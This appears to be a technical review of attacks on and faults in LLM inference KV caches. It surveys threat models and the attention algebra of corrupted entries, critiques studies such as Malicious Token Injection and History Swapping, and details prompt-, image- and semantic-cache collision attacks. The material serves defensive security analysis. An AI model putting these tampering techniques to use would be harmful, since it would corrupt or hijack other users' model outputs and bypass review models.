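A tenant with only an API account writes to the cache with every prompt, because the engine stores the prompt's keys and values. The tenant chooses only the text, while the engine computes the keys and values and picks the block that holds them. Unless the engine has a memory-handling bug, tampering therefore succeeds only when a lookup gives that block to a request it is wrong for.

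The attacker in Wu and colleagues' threat model sees answers, delays and error codes. Their attacks on prefix caching require the service's system prompt or, in one case, the victim's entire input. They also list obstacles for the attacker. Legitimate requests keep popular prefixes in the cache, which leaves little room for a substitute. Rate limits and usage charges cap the number of attempts, and the planted content must still convince whoever reads it. The attacker doesn't always have to submit the material directly, because an image on the open web can reach the cache when an automated agent fetches it.

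*Mirage* (2026), a paper on stopping timing leaks, assumes an attacker can flood the cache with unrelated requests until the engine evicts other tenants' blocks. The engine recomputes evicted blocks when it next needs them, so the attack slows other tenants' requests but doesn't break integrity. *Governing the KV Cache* assumes that a tenant cannot send requests in another tenant's name. Someone with a stolen API key can, and if the operator assigns one salt per account, the thief can also access the victim's part of the cache.

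A cloud provider may run a customer's programs on the same server as someone else's engine. Wang and colleagues assume that the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that keeps virtual machines apart) work correctly, so their attacker cannot read or write the engine's memory and has to disturb it physically. The attacker uses Rowhammer, which means accessing certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows.

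Upgrading the serving engine can change which programs could attack the block table, because the table's location depends on the version. vLLM's older model runner keeps the table in the server's main memory, so an attacker needs a program that runs on the CPU. The newer runner, which has been the default since version 0.25 for dense models (those that use all their weights for every token), keeps it in GPU memory, where an attacker would need a way to flip bits.

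An attacker needs more knowledge to target a chosen victim than to target an arbitrary user. The attacker can use the tokenizer, chat template and block size to work out which entry in a request's row covers the text of interest, but the physical block depends on the allocator's state. A freshly started vLLM instance assigns block numbers in ascending order, so they are predictable. Once it has used every number, the order depends on all users' earlier requests, and Wang and colleagues' prediction method stops working. A fault may then expose or alter a request from someone other than the chosen victim, or have no effect.

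A busy engine soon leaves its predictable initial state. A cache for one million tokens has 62,500 blocks of 16 tokens, and with prefix caching on, about 125 different requests of 8,000 tokens will use them all. An operator who shuts down idle engines and starts new ones on demand restores that state each time.

### Storage, insiders and accidents

A shared cache store can be tampered with by people who have no access to the engine's machine, such as storage administrators and anyone who controls another program with write permission. Song and colleagues audited three connectors for vLLM and found that all of them build the lookup key from the tokens and a few facts about the model, such as its name and number format. The key contains no secret, so it can be used to find the entry that matches a prompt but not to verify that a legitimate worker wrote it. An ordinary checksum stored beside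 the data can't verify this either if one person can rewrite both.

Read access is also serious, because Luo and colleagues recovered users' text from unencrypted caches. Wang and colleagues name the records of offloaded and transferred blocks as further targets for faults but leave the tests to future work. None of the integrity studies compared below has an attacker at the store or on the network, although it is now common to keep caches in a store and to send them over a network.

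Someone who controls the engine can break all four conditions, and can just as easily change the weights, the system prompt or the finished answer. They might choose to tamper with the cache because this leaves the prompt logs and weight files unchanged, and the evidence disappears when the engine evicts the block. Hossain and colleagues also note that changes to the cache bypass input filters. Integrity checks inside the same engine offer little protection here, because whoever controls the engine can switch them off. Most insiders have less access. An employee who is only allowed to upload adapters can still violate the lookup condition, even by accident, if the store identifies adapters by file path and the employee puts new weights under an old path.

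A cache can be corrupted without an attacker. In Song and colleagues' integrity tests, clients send well-formed requests, and the errors come from normal operations. During a rolling update, for example, workers with old and new weights run at the same time and may share a store. Hardware also causes errors, and Noor and colleagues treat silent data corruption as unavoidable in large GPU clusters. Cloudflare writes that at its request volumes, "even a one-in-a-billion mistake would show up regularly". If a service answers 100,000 requests a day with 1,000 tokens each, it runs about 100 million token steps a day, so one error per billion steps would produce a wrong read every ten days.

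Attackers can also exploit bugs. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026) reports that in Cloudflare's GLM-5.3 incident, 155 answers to extremely long prompts could contain text from other customers' requests. The fault occurred without an attack, but until Cloudflare fixed it, any customer who knew the trigger could have sent such a prompt on purpose. Operators should therefore also list such bugs under "requests only".

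### How published studies describe their attackers

Papers on cache tampering assume attackers with very different levels of access, though they often describe the threat in similar terms. At one end, *HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can send ordinary requests but cannot access the stored data. At the other, Hossain and colleagues assume an attacker who can write directly to cached keys.

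| Study | Access the attacker has | Knowledge the attacker needs | How the researchers changed what a request reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Ordinary requests to a shared cache | For prefix caches, the system prompt or the full input | Sent requests to vLLM and to GPTCache, a semantic cache |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary requests to an engine that reuses passages at any position | That the engine works this way | Prepared text on a local model, then let the engine cache it |
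| Wang and colleagues | Ordinary requests, code on the machine and one induced fault | Tokenizer, chat template, engine settings | Overwrote a table entry in software; in other tests, used Rowhammer |
| Yamamoto and Matsuura | A place on the same GPU and the ability to flip any chosen bit | In effect, where the shared prefix blocks are | Patched vLLM to flip the bit |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Direct write access to the live cache | Enough to compute replacement state | Overwrote blocks with state from another text |
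| Hossain and colleagues | Direct write access to cached keys | Which layer and position to change | Added noise to keys, erased them or rotated them |
| Song and colleagues | None, for the integrity tests | None | Let workers with different configurations share a store |

The conclusion of *HijackKV* depends on the engine. Suppose an attacker sends their own text followed by a company's FAQ page, and a colleague later sends a different text followed by the same page. Under prefix caching, the colleague's request misses the cache for that page because the texts before it differ. On an engine that reuses cached passages at any position and shares them between users, the colleague receives keys and values that the model computed after the attacker's text. The same account therefore lets the attacker tamper with the cache only on the second engine.

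Zhang and colleagues state that their attacker must know the engine reuses passages this way, but need not know the exact model, the cache's contents or other users' prompts. Their claim to be the first to hijack a model's output without system-level access is overstated, because Wu and colleagues presented attacks made through ordinary requests months earlier, at a conference in February 2026.

The experiments assume that the attacker can write directly to the cache, so they measure only the damage. Hossain and colleagues justify this assumption by citing "compromised runtimes or misconfigured shared deployments", yet they rule out changes to prompts and weights. An attacker who had compromised the runtime would hardly be limited in that way. The restriction makes more sense as an experimental control, because it isolates the effect of the keys. An operator worried about tenants with API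 accounts learns little from these results about the likelihood of an attack, since such tenants cannot add noise to a stored key. The results are more useful to an operator worried about accidents, because a wrong key has the same effect whatever caused it, although a single flipped bit looks very different from noise across a whole vector.

Yamamoto and Matsuura's attacker can choose any bit among values that occupy 6.75 MiB for Qwen3-8B, on a test machine with 128 GB of memory. A uniformly random bit flip in that memory would hit one of these values about once in 18,000 times. They measure the damage after a hit, so that measurement cannot estimate risk on its own.

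Tying the threat to cases where attacker and victim share a salt group seems too narrow for a physical fault, since a salt does not protect the memory that holds a block. Sharing a salt may still help the attacker, who can keep the target block in the cache by requesting the same prefix.

Wang and colleagues came closer to their stated attacker by producing real bit flips with Rowhammer. But they used a kernel module, which runs with the operating system's privileges, to put the block table in a vulnerable memory location, and they paused the engine while hammering. The attacker in their threat model can do neither. Their tests show that a physical bit flip can redirect a request and change the answer, but not that a tenant could do this without that help.

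Defences likewise depend on their assumptions about the attacker. *Mirage* claims a provable defence against an API client who times requests, but excludes anyone with privileged access. An operator therefore cannot rely on that guarantee against an attacker who writes to the store.

### One assistant in three deployments

A company might have an assistant that answers employees' questions about its travel rules, using a fixed system prompt and a rulebook. The company could run it on a dedicated instance, on an engine that several departments share, or on a public service. *Powering the agents*, by Chen, Flansburg and colleagues, describes how Cloudflare offers both dedicated instances and serverless endpoints, where the customer manages no machines. Cloudflare also sells containers in which customers can run code.

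| Case | Dedicated instance | Shared engine in one company | Public multi-tenant service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests only | Only the assistant's own users and the documents it reads | Any employee with access | Any customer |
| Code on the same machine | If other customers use the hardware | If staff run other jobs there | If the provider runs customers' code there |
| Cache network or storage | If the cache leaves the machine | If the cache leaves the machine | If the cache leaves the machine, as in many large services |
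| Insider or compromised engine | Applies | Applies | Applies, and the customer can check least |
| No adversary | Applies | Applies | Applies, at the highest volume |

A dedicated instance removes other tenants from the engine. As Wang and colleagues point out, a corrupted block-table entry can then no longer lead to another customer's text, because each instance has its own pool of blocks. Another customer's program could still flip bits if only the engine is dedicated and the program runs on the same server. The company should also ask whether the provider connects its dedicated engines to a common cache store, because in Song and colleagues' timing attack, the attacker and victim used different engine instances and shared only the store.

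On the departments' shared engine, the possible attackers have less motive than strangers but know far more. Employees may be able to read the system prompt, and they all use the same rulebook, the kind of common text that Zhang and colleagues' attacker exploits. If data scientists run their own jobs on the same GPU servers, they belong under "code on the same machine". If the cache store is an ordinary company file server, many people could have write permission.

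Any paying customer can send requests to a public service, and Cloudflare reports that hundreds of requests read and write pages of one physical cache. But this does not let customers run programs on the machine. They supply text, and the engine controls which memory is accessed and when. Rowhammer requires a program that accesses chosen memory rows at high speed, and Wang and colleagues ran theirs as a separate process beside the engine. Their attacker must therefore be able to both send requests to the victim's engine and run a program on its server to cause the fault.

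The word "tenant" can obscure the difference between sending requests to a model and running code on its server. Yamamoto and Matsuura write that their attacker needs only the software privileges of a normal tenant, but the tenants in their scenario submit requests, which gives them no obvious way to hammer memory. Wang and colleagues include hosted model services among the places where attacker and victim may share a machine, but this is true only if the attacker can also run a program on the server that hosts the engine. A provider that sells both model access and containers for customers' code, as Cloudflare does, needs to know whether it ever runs the two on the same hardware.

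## How a changed key or value alters the answer

A few lines of algebra give the exact effect of a wrong number in the cache on a single attention head, regardless of how the error arose. The effect on the finished answer is harder to predict because the change passes through later layers and later tokens. Researchers have therefore overwritten caches on purpose and compared the answers.

### The effect on one attention head

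Take one query in one head. Let $a_j$ be its attention weight on position $j$, so that the head's output is $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$. The weights depend on the query and the keys but not on the values. If the stored value at position $j$ changes from $v_j$ to $v_j + u$, the weights stay the same and the output moves by

$$o' - o = a_j\,u$$

With a weight of 0.05, a value entry that changes from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the same entry of the output by 0.05.

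A changed key acts through the attention score. If the damage adds $\delta$ to $k_j$, the score changes by

$$\Delta = \frac{q \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In the softmax, this multiplies $e^{s_j}$ by $e^{\Delta}$ and leaves the exponentials of the other positions alone. Dividing by the new total gives the new weight:

$$a_j' = \frac{a_j e^{\Delta}}{1 - a_j + a_j e^{\Delta}}$$

All the other weights shrink or grow by a common factor, so their proportions stay the same. The weighted mean of the other values, $m_j = \frac{1}{1-a_j}\sum_{t \ne j} a_t v_t$, therefore doesn't change either. The old output is $a_j v_j + (1-a_j)\,m_j$, and the new one has $a_j'$ in place of $a_j$. Subtracting gives

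$$o' - o = (a_j' - a_j)(v_j - m_j)$$

Suppose the weight is 0.05 and $\Delta = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. The new weight is $0.2 / (0.95 + 0.2)$, or about 0.174. If one entry of $v_j$ is 1 and the other values average 0.2 there, that entry of the output rises by $0.124 \times 0.8$, or about 0.1. The same $\Delta$ has much less effect on a weight that is already close to 0 or 1:

| Weight before | Weight after $\Delta = \ln 4$ | Change |
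|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 0.174 | 0.124 |
| 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 (the maximum for this $\Delta$) |
| 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.073 |

If only one entry of the key is wrong, that entry must change a lot to produce a $\Delta$ of this size. Keys in Qwen3-8B have 128 entries and attention divides the dot product by $\sqrt{128}$, so the change in the entry times the matching entry of the query must be about 15.7. If the query entry is 2, the key entry has to change by nearly 8. The effect also depends on the query, and each later token brings a new one, so a damaged key can gain attention from one token and lose it from the next, while a damaged value pushes the output in the same direction every time.

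A damaged key can change a head's output only within limits, because the output is still a weighted average of the stored values as long as all numbers stay finite. At worst, one position takes all the weight and the output becomes that position's value, $v_j$. Damage to a value has no such limit, because the value itself can become so large that even a small weight gives an enormous output.

At the other extreme, when $\Delta$ goes to minus infinity, the weight falls to zero and the output moves by $-a_j(v_j - m_j)$. The same thing happens when an engine deletes a position to save memory. *DropKV* (2026), a paper about such deletions, gives the shift as

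$$\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(o - v_j)$$

The two expressions agree because $o - v_j = (1-a_j)(m_j - v_j)$. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) states that, as a consequence, a token matters only if it receives attention and its value differs from the head's current output.

### Why a zeroed key is not a deleted one

Overwriting a key with zeros gives its position a score of 0, so the token still receives attention, sometimes more than before. If two positions have scores 1 and −2, their weights are 0.95 and 0.05. Zeroing the second key raises its score to 0 and its weight to 0.27. If every key in a layer is zero, all positions get equal weight.

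When the value is zero as well, the position still receives attention weight but adds nothing to the head's output, so the output shrinks. One of the vLLM bugs that Cheong and colleagues list, in which the engine marks a block as ready before filling it, would have this effect if the memory contained zeros. To delete a token properly, the engine has to exclude its position from the softmax.

### From one head to the next token

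The head's output passes through a matrix called the output projection, and the layer adds the result to the vector that represents the current token. Every later layer starts from this changed vector. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a final matrix to get the logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

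Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, follow this path to decide which cache entries an engine can safely delete. Their approximation for the change in the logits is

$$\Delta z \approx W J \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{\text{heads}} W^O\, \Delta o$$

Here $\Delta o$ is the change in a head's output, $W^O$ is that head's part of the output projection, $J$ describes how the final normalisation responds to a small change, and $W$ is the final matrix. The formula includes only what each layer adds directly and omits any resulting changes in the layers in between.

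Hwang and colleagues tested the formula on LLaMA3.1-8B with long documents, deleting many cache entries at a time and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. Ranking the deletions by the formula gave a correlation of 0.77 with the true ranking, compared with 0.53 for the size of the change in head outputs and 0.45 for an attention-based score. Attention alone is therefore a rather poor guide to the damage. The formula does better but still misses part of the effect, and they note that later queries may amplify or dampen the change.

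Later layers may tend to absorb errors from earlier ones. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in a model's intermediate results while it computed the first token of an answer. In Phi-3.5-mini, which has 32 layers, accuracy on a set of science questions stayed between 81.26% and 82.21% when the fault was in any of the first 29 layers. It fell to between 80.16% and 80.39% when the fault was in one of the last three. They suggest that an error near the end has too few layers left to correct it. But these faults were in temporary results, whereas the model rereads a damaged cache entry at every decode step.

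Repeated reading also spreads the damage. When the vector for a new token is slightly wrong, so are the keys and values that later layers compute from it, and the engine adds these to the cache. For the next token, the engine reads both the original error and the new ones. Restoring the correct number would fix the first error but leave the others in place. An operator who finds a damaged block halfway through an answer therefore has to discard everything the engine computed after reading that block.

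A changed key or value may not visibly affect the text. Suppose the engine always picks the most probable token and the two highest logits are 10.0 and 9.9. A disturbance that raises the second logit by slightly more than 0.1 relative to the first changes the choice, but the same disturbance would have no effect on the choice if the gap were 5. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) found in *From Token Changes to Task Failures* that single bit flips changed answers mainly where the top two tokens were nearly tied. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can change too, because the model generates each later token from the altered text. When the altered answer still reads like a normal one, the result is called silent divergence.

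### Malicious Token Injection and its theorem

Hossain and colleagues call their method Malicious Token Injection. It injects no tokens, but changes cached keys at chosen layers and steps in one of three main ways:

- **Gaussian noise** adds a random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each entry of a key.
- **Zeroing** replaces a share of the keys with zeros.
- **Rotation** turns a key by a given angle without changing its length. This alters the scores because the query does not turn with it.

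The formula for $\Delta$ implies that the noise changes a score by a random amount whose standard deviation is $\sigma$ times the root-mean-square size of the query's entries. If that size is 1, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ typically changes the exponential of a score by about 10%. Noise with $\sigma = 1$ typically multiplies or divides it by about 2.7, and noise with $\sigma = 5$ by about 148, so chance largely determines which positions get attention.

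Hossain and colleagues also offer a theorem, which would be useful to defenders if it held. It states that when the damage to each key has length at most $\varepsilon$, the change in the next-token logits satisfies

$$\lVert \Delta z \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon\,\lVert q \rVert_2$$

An operator could then work out how much damage is too small to matter. The proof in the appendix first shows, correctly, that no attention score moves by more than $\varepsilon \lVert q \rVert_2 / \sqrt{d}$. It then combines the positions, "scaling back to logits", to reach the bound. But attention scores correspond to earlier positions in the text, not to words in the vocabulary as next-token logits do. The inequality omits the values, the output projection, the later layers and the final matrix, which all come between the scores and the logits.

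The inequality can't hold for logits, because doubling every number in the final matrix $W$ doubles every change in the logits but leaves $\varepsilon$ and $q$ the same. Repeated doubling eventually breaks any bound of this form, unless the damage had no effect on the logits.

The proof also has two smaller problems. If damage of length $\varepsilon$ hits each of $n$ keys, the combined change in the scores can reach $\sqrt{n/d}$ times the stated bound, so the bound can fail once $n$ exceeds $d$. With 128 entries per key, that takes 129 damaged positions, or just over eight KV blocks. The main text avoids this problem by letting $\varepsilon$ stand for the total damage. The proof also assumes that layer normalisation never enlarges a change, but normalisation divides by the spread of a vector's entries, so if the spread is 0.1, it can make a small change ten times larger.

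The measurements that accompany the theorem do not support it:

| Model and layer | Size of the damage | Stated bound | Measured change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 6.16 | 7.4 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, layer 12 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2, layer 3 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.13 |

Hossain and colleagues write that the measured changes always fall below the bound, but in two of the three rows the bound is zero and the measured change is nonzero. Most likely, nothing was damaged in those two runs, and the logits vary by about 0.14 even without damage. If so, the 0.14 in the first row may also be ordinary variation.

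The bound on each attention score is still correct, and it implies a bound on how far the attention weights can shift. Both bounds are useful, but an operator cannot determine from them whether the answer will change.

### What noise did to the answers

The most quoted results come from two standard tests. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In SQuAD, it picks out the words in a passage that answer a question, and the F1 score measures how well its answer overlaps with the correct one. All the changes below were to keys in layer 3.

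| Change to the keys | SST-2 accuracy (%) | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 77.4 |
| Noise, $\sigma = 1$ | 88.0 | 65.4 |
| Noise, $\sigma = 3$ | 75.5 | 13.3 |
| Noise, $\sigma = 5$ | 69.5 | 7.2 |
| Half the keys zeroed | 90.0 | 63.0 |
| 80% of the keys zeroed | 89.5 | 67.1 |
| Rotation by 90° | 88.5 | – |
| Rotation by 180° | 90.5 | – |

The collapse on SQuAD fits the algebra. A model has to attend to particular positions to pick out the right words, and strong noise disrupts that attention. Noise interferes less with judging the overall tone of a short sentence, since many of its words indicate the same tone.

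The drop from 77.4 to 7.2 came from noise 25 times stronger than the highest level listed in the experimental setup, $\sigma = 0.2$. The setup also lists zeroing of up to 5% of the keys, but the table reports 50% and 80%. Oddly, zeroing 80% did less harm on SQuAD than zeroing 50%. A zeroed key can gain or lose attention, so the harm need not grow steadily, but the difference could also be chance. The SST-2 scores all move in steps of half a point, which would fit a test of 200 sentences. If so, the loss from a 180° rotation amounts to one sentence.

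An adversarial perturbation of size 2 also lowered the SST-2 score by half a point. We can learn little from this about whether a skilled attacker does better than random noise, because the noise was much larger. If a key has 64 entries, noise with $\sigma = 5$ has a length of about 40.

Hossain and colleagues do not name the model behind this table. Elsewhere they used GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and Gemma-7B, which generate text token by token and have a KV cache. But they used DistilBERT, an encoder-only model, to test which layers are most sensitive. DistilBERT processes the whole text at once and has no decode phase, so it has no cache to corrupt. The experiment shows how corrupted keys affect attention, but it can't show how errors build up while a model writes an answer.

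The differences between DistilBERT's layers are also tiny. Hossain and colleagues measured the effect of damage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It was 0.0367 for damage in layer 1 and 0.0447 for layer 3, and they conclude that middle layers are more fragile. But both figures are below the variation they report between undamaged runs with different random seeds, which is up to 0.05.

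So does one of their three results on next-token probabilities:

| Model and text | Change to the keys | Divergence | Loss of accuracy (%) | Change in perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Wikipedia articles | Noise | 0.01 | 6.7 | +5.8 |
| GPT-2 medium, film reviews | Rotation | 0.57 | 16.7 | +130.6 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, newspaper text | Zeroing | 0.20 | 0.0 | −43.1 |

The other two are well above it, so damaged keys can shift the probabilities. But the model, the text and the type of damage all change from row to row, so we can't tell which of them accounts for the differences.

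The 43% fall in perplexity in the last row is puzzling, because perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a fall that large would normally be a large improvement. Hossain and colleagues think the model had become overconfident. That would lower perplexity on text the model wrote itself, but misplaced confidence raises perplexity on a fixed text.

### Retrieval, agents and defences

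Many services retrieve documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. Hossain and colleagues tested such a pipeline on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. A second model estimated the probability that the documents supported each answer, and the researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if the estimate was below 0.5.

| Stage of the disturbance | Mean support, clean | Mean support, disturbed | Change in hallucinations |
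|---|---|---|---|
| Before retrieval | 0.3245 | 0.3216 | −1.0% |
| After retrieval, in the documents | 0.3245 | 0.2874 | +5.0% |
| Only while writing the answer | 0.3245 | 0.3196 | 0.0% |

Damage to the representation of the documents mattered most, as expected. If the mean support for clean answers is 0.3245, at most 65% of them can score 0.5 or more, so at least 35% already counted as hallucinations. This contradicts the paper's reason for regarding the extra 5% as serious, which is that hallucinations were rare to begin with.

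It is also unclear how much of this experiment concerns the cache. The paper describes the first disturbance as query corruption and mentions "adversarial instructions" when discussing the third. Both sound like changes to the text. If so, the cache held the correct keys and values for the altered text, and its integrity was intact.

Mild damage did not change success rates for agents, which work through a task in several steps, when they used the small model Phi-3 Mini. Hossain and colleagues suggest that feedback from each step helps agents recover. But one of the two agent frameworks in their results, AutoGPT, had a success rate of 0% before any damage, so its rate could not fall. The other, ReAct, succeeded in a third of cases with and without damage. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that this low starting point may hide an effect.

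The defence tests have a similar flaw. Hossain and colleagues tried three defences on a task called MRPC, in which a model decides whether two sentences mean the same:

- resetting the cache, which clears the entries of one layer from time to time;
- hiding random subsets of keys and values;
- averaging attention over time to smooth out sudden changes.

LLaMA-2 and GPT-2 medium scored 60.0% under attack with each of the three defences. They scored the same with no defence, which was no lower than in the clean run, so the test gives no evidence that any of the defences works. The undefended models faced only zeroing, whereas two of the defences faced noise or rotation instead. About two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC have the same meaning, so a model that always answered yes would probably beat 60%.

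Gemma-7B scored 0.0% in every condition, including the clean one. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between its tokenizer and the labels. Huang and colleagues warn, from their own fault tests, that when a model does badly without faults, noise hides the effect of the faults.

Even if these defences limited the damage, two of them would do it by changing what attention reads. An engine that hides random entries or averages over time no longer carries out the declared computation, unless the operator declares that step too.

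### History Swapping

Noise degrades a cache without adding any particular content. Ganesh and colleagues tried to steer a model towards a subject of their choice, using a method they call History Swapping. Partway through the model's answer about espresso, they replaced the most recent part of the cache with state from a text about the life of a star. They left the prompt and the text already written unchanged.

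Four parameters define each test:

| Parameter | Meaning | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| `swap_token` | When the swap happens | After 20%, 40% or 60% of the target length |
| `swap_percent` | Share of the cached positions replaced, counted back from the newest | 25%, 50% or 75% |
| `layers_affect_percent` | Share of the layers replaced | 25% or 100% |
| `from_beginning` | Whether the replaced layers are the first or the last ones | First or last |

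The tests covered four Qwen 3 models, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and target lengths of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. In 64 of the 324 configurations, or about 20%, the output moved clearly to the new topic.

That average conceals a sharp division. All 64 were among the tests that replaced every layer, and replacing a quarter of the layers never changed the topic. The choice between first and last layers means nothing when all are replaced, so the total of 324 implies 108 tests with every layer and 216 with a quarter of them. The swap therefore succeeded in 64 of 108 full-layer tests, or 59%, and in none of the others. (The introduction to the study says that overwriting later layers can redirect the text consistently, which these results contradict.)

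A possible reason is that each layer adds its output to the vector for each new token, so if three quarters of the layers still read the state of the espresso text, they keep adding information about espresso. Ganesh and colleagues did not test shares between 25% and 100%, so nobody knows at what share the change occurs.

The true success rate for full-layer swaps may be higher than 59%, because many of the late swaps in the 4,096-token group probably never took place. With a target of 2,048 tokens, a setting of 40% meant a swap at about token 819. By the same rule, a setting of 60% with a target of 4,096 would mean a swap at about token 2,458. But three quarters of the answers in the 4,096-token group ended by token 2,139, and Ganesh and colleagues report similar lengths for all swap times.

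The successful swaps did not all look alike. Some answers changed to stars at once and stayed there, some drifted back to coffee, and others continued about coffee for hundreds of tokens before changing. Three runs with Qwen3-8B differed only in how much of the cache was replaced:

| Share replaced | Result |
|---|---|
| 25% | About 800 more tokens on coffee, then a move to stars |
| 50% | Repetition of patterns such as "1000" until the length limit |
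| 75% | An immediate move to stars, with a table on espresso near the end |

This may not be an effect of the share, because the models used their default settings, which for Qwen 3 include random sampling, and the study appears to have one run per configuration. Repeating the 50% run could produce a different result. The copied keys also came from the beginning of the star text and went into a later part of the espresso answer. Common implementations of Qwen 3 store keys with their position already encoded, and the study describes no correction for this. Some of the collapses may therefore be due to mismatched positions rather than to the change of subject.

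The table on espresso appeared near the end of answers in both successful and unsuccessful tests, even when the model had already written at length about stars. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the model settles parts of its plan early and that this plan remains in the blocks they did not replace. A simpler possible explanation is that the cached prompt, which was about espresso, remained intact.

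Partial swaps had smaller effects, which shows that an overwrite can disturb a text without changing its subject. In a test with Qwen3-14B, swapping the last quarter of the layers at about token 1,228 made a numbered list jump back from item 8 to item 6, while swapping the first quarter left the list in order. The same pattern appeared at about token 819 but not at about token 409.

The paper's main measure would miss many such errors. It compares stretches of 60 tokens with sample texts about coffee and stars, and the paper gives no cut-off for a clear change. An answer that stays on espresso but recommends the wrong water temperature would show no change of topic. The 260 tests without a change of topic may therefore include cases of silent divergence.

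### Which real faults these tests resemble

Both studies assume direct write access to the cache. Ganesh and colleagues think an attacker could get this access through a store of saved prefixes or while the cached state moves between pieces of hardware. Yamamoto and Matsuura consider such access a stronger ability than causing one hardware fault. The experiments can still show what happens after a wrong read, including an accidental one.

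History Swapping most closely resembles a known type of fault. Each KV block covers every layer, so if a wrong block-table entry sends a request to another customer's block, or the engine reuses a block too early, all layers receive the foreign state together. This corresponds to the full-layer tests, so the failure of partial swaps offers no protection. The foreign state is also well-formed, so a check for unusually large or invalid numbers would not detect it.

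The noise tests resemble real failures less closely, because hardware faults rarely add independent random errors to every key in a layer. Rounding to a smaller number format does produce small errors throughout a cache, so an operator could repeat the tests with realistic noise levels to learn how much rounding a task tolerates. The large-noise result on SQuAD is more of a warning about the choice of task, because the same damage that ruined the answers there lowered the SST-2 score by 21.5 points.

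Both studies provide limited evidence about small faults. A single wrong entry in the block table affects one block of 16 tokens, and neither study tested a swap that small. Even the smallest swap at token 819 replaced around 200 positions, or about 13 blocks.

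## Tampering through ordinary requests

A tenant with only an API account can tamper with another customer's request by getting a lookup to return the wrong entry. Wu and colleagues found faults in existing software at several steps of the lookup, from turning the input into bytes to matching the key, and built six types of attack from them:

| Type | Cache | What the attacker needs | What a later request gets |
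|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt collision | Prefix | The system prompt | State of the attacker's text in place of part of the system prompt |
| Full prompt collision | Prefix | The victim's whole input | State of a different prompt |
| Block-wise collision | Prefix | The system prompt | State of an earlier block in place of a later one |
| Multimodal collision | Image | Two files that share a key | The processed form of a different image |
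| Semantic poisoning | Semantic | A question similar to a common one | An answer to the attacker's question |
| Semantic poisoning with retrieval | Semantic | A question that retrieves similar documents | An answer to the attacker's question |

Some of these collisions also let harmful content pass a model that reviews code or images, because the model uses the cached state of harmless content instead. Wu and colleagues ran all their tests on their own machines, with vLLM 0.6.4 and GPTCache 0.1.44, and attacked no live service.

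### Different inputs, identical bytes

vLLM used to identify an image by its pixel bytes alone. MITRE's *CVE-2025-46722*, the public record of this flaw, gives the example of one image of 30 by 100 pixels and another of 100 by 30. The same thing happens with six pixels, 1 1 1 0 0 0. In two rows of three they make a white bar above a black one, and in three rows of two they make a staircase, but the bytes are the same. vLLM computed the key with BLAKE3, a cryptographic hash function, which made no difference, because any function gives the same output for the same input.

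Some image formats store a number for each pixel and a separate palette that assigns a colour to each number. vLLM also left the palette out of the cache key, so two pictures with the same numbers and opposite colours shared a key. Video and raw tensors (arrays of numbers) had similar problems with their dimensions. Audio was less exposed because vLLM loads it as a single one-dimensional sequence, with no shape to leave out of the key.

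The remedy is canonical serialisation: converting every input to one standard form that includes everything affecting its meaning. Since version 0.9.0, vLLM has converted images to a single colour format and added their dimensions to the bytes it hashes. TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's engine, adopted the same method. Wu and colleagues also found the pixel-bytes shortcut in other projects, including Hugging Face's Diffusers library and a research model from Apple. They were still in contact with the developers when they published.

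They also count one fault in text handling. Some tokenizers replace every character they don't know with the same "unknown" token, so two different strings can become identical token sequences. This is harmless for a prefix cache, because the model would receive the same tokens for both strings and the correct state is therefore the same. But a semantic cache derives its keys with a separate embedding model, which may have its own tokenizer, so two questions that the main model can distinguish may get the same key.

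### Chance collisions in 64 bits

When Wu and colleagues examined it, vLLM gave each KV block a 64-bit key from Python's built-in hash function. There are far more possible texts than keys, so some texts must share one. If the engine has $n$ keys and each is a random choice among $N = 2^{64}$ values, there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and each pair matches with probability $1/N$. The probability of at least one match, known as the birthday bound, is about

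$$P \approx 1 - e^{-n^2/2N}$$

OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), a copy of vLLM's own security advisory, assumes a cache that holds 50,000 prompts of 300 tokens. With 16 tokens per block, each prompt has 18.75 blocks on average and the cache has 937,500 keys. The chance that any two of these match is about one in 42 million. A new prompt brings another 18.75 keys, and the chance that one of them matches a stored key by accident is

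$$\frac{18.75 \times 937{,}500}{2^{64}} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-13}$$

This agrees with the advisory's figure of one collision per trillion requests. At 100,000 requests a day, a collision would take nearly 29,000 years, so 64 bits are plenty unless someone is trying to cause one.

An attacker who knows the hash function can try texts on a private computer without sending the service a single request. How many tries this takes depends on whether the attacker may choose both texts or has to match one that already exists, such as a company's system prompt. For a perfect hash function the numbers are:

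| Key length | Tries for an even chance that some two texts match | Average tries to match one given text |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 39,000 | $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ |
| 64 bits | $5.1 \times 10^{9}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 128 bits | $2.2 \times 10^{19}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| 256 bits | $4.0 \times 10^{38}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{77}$ |

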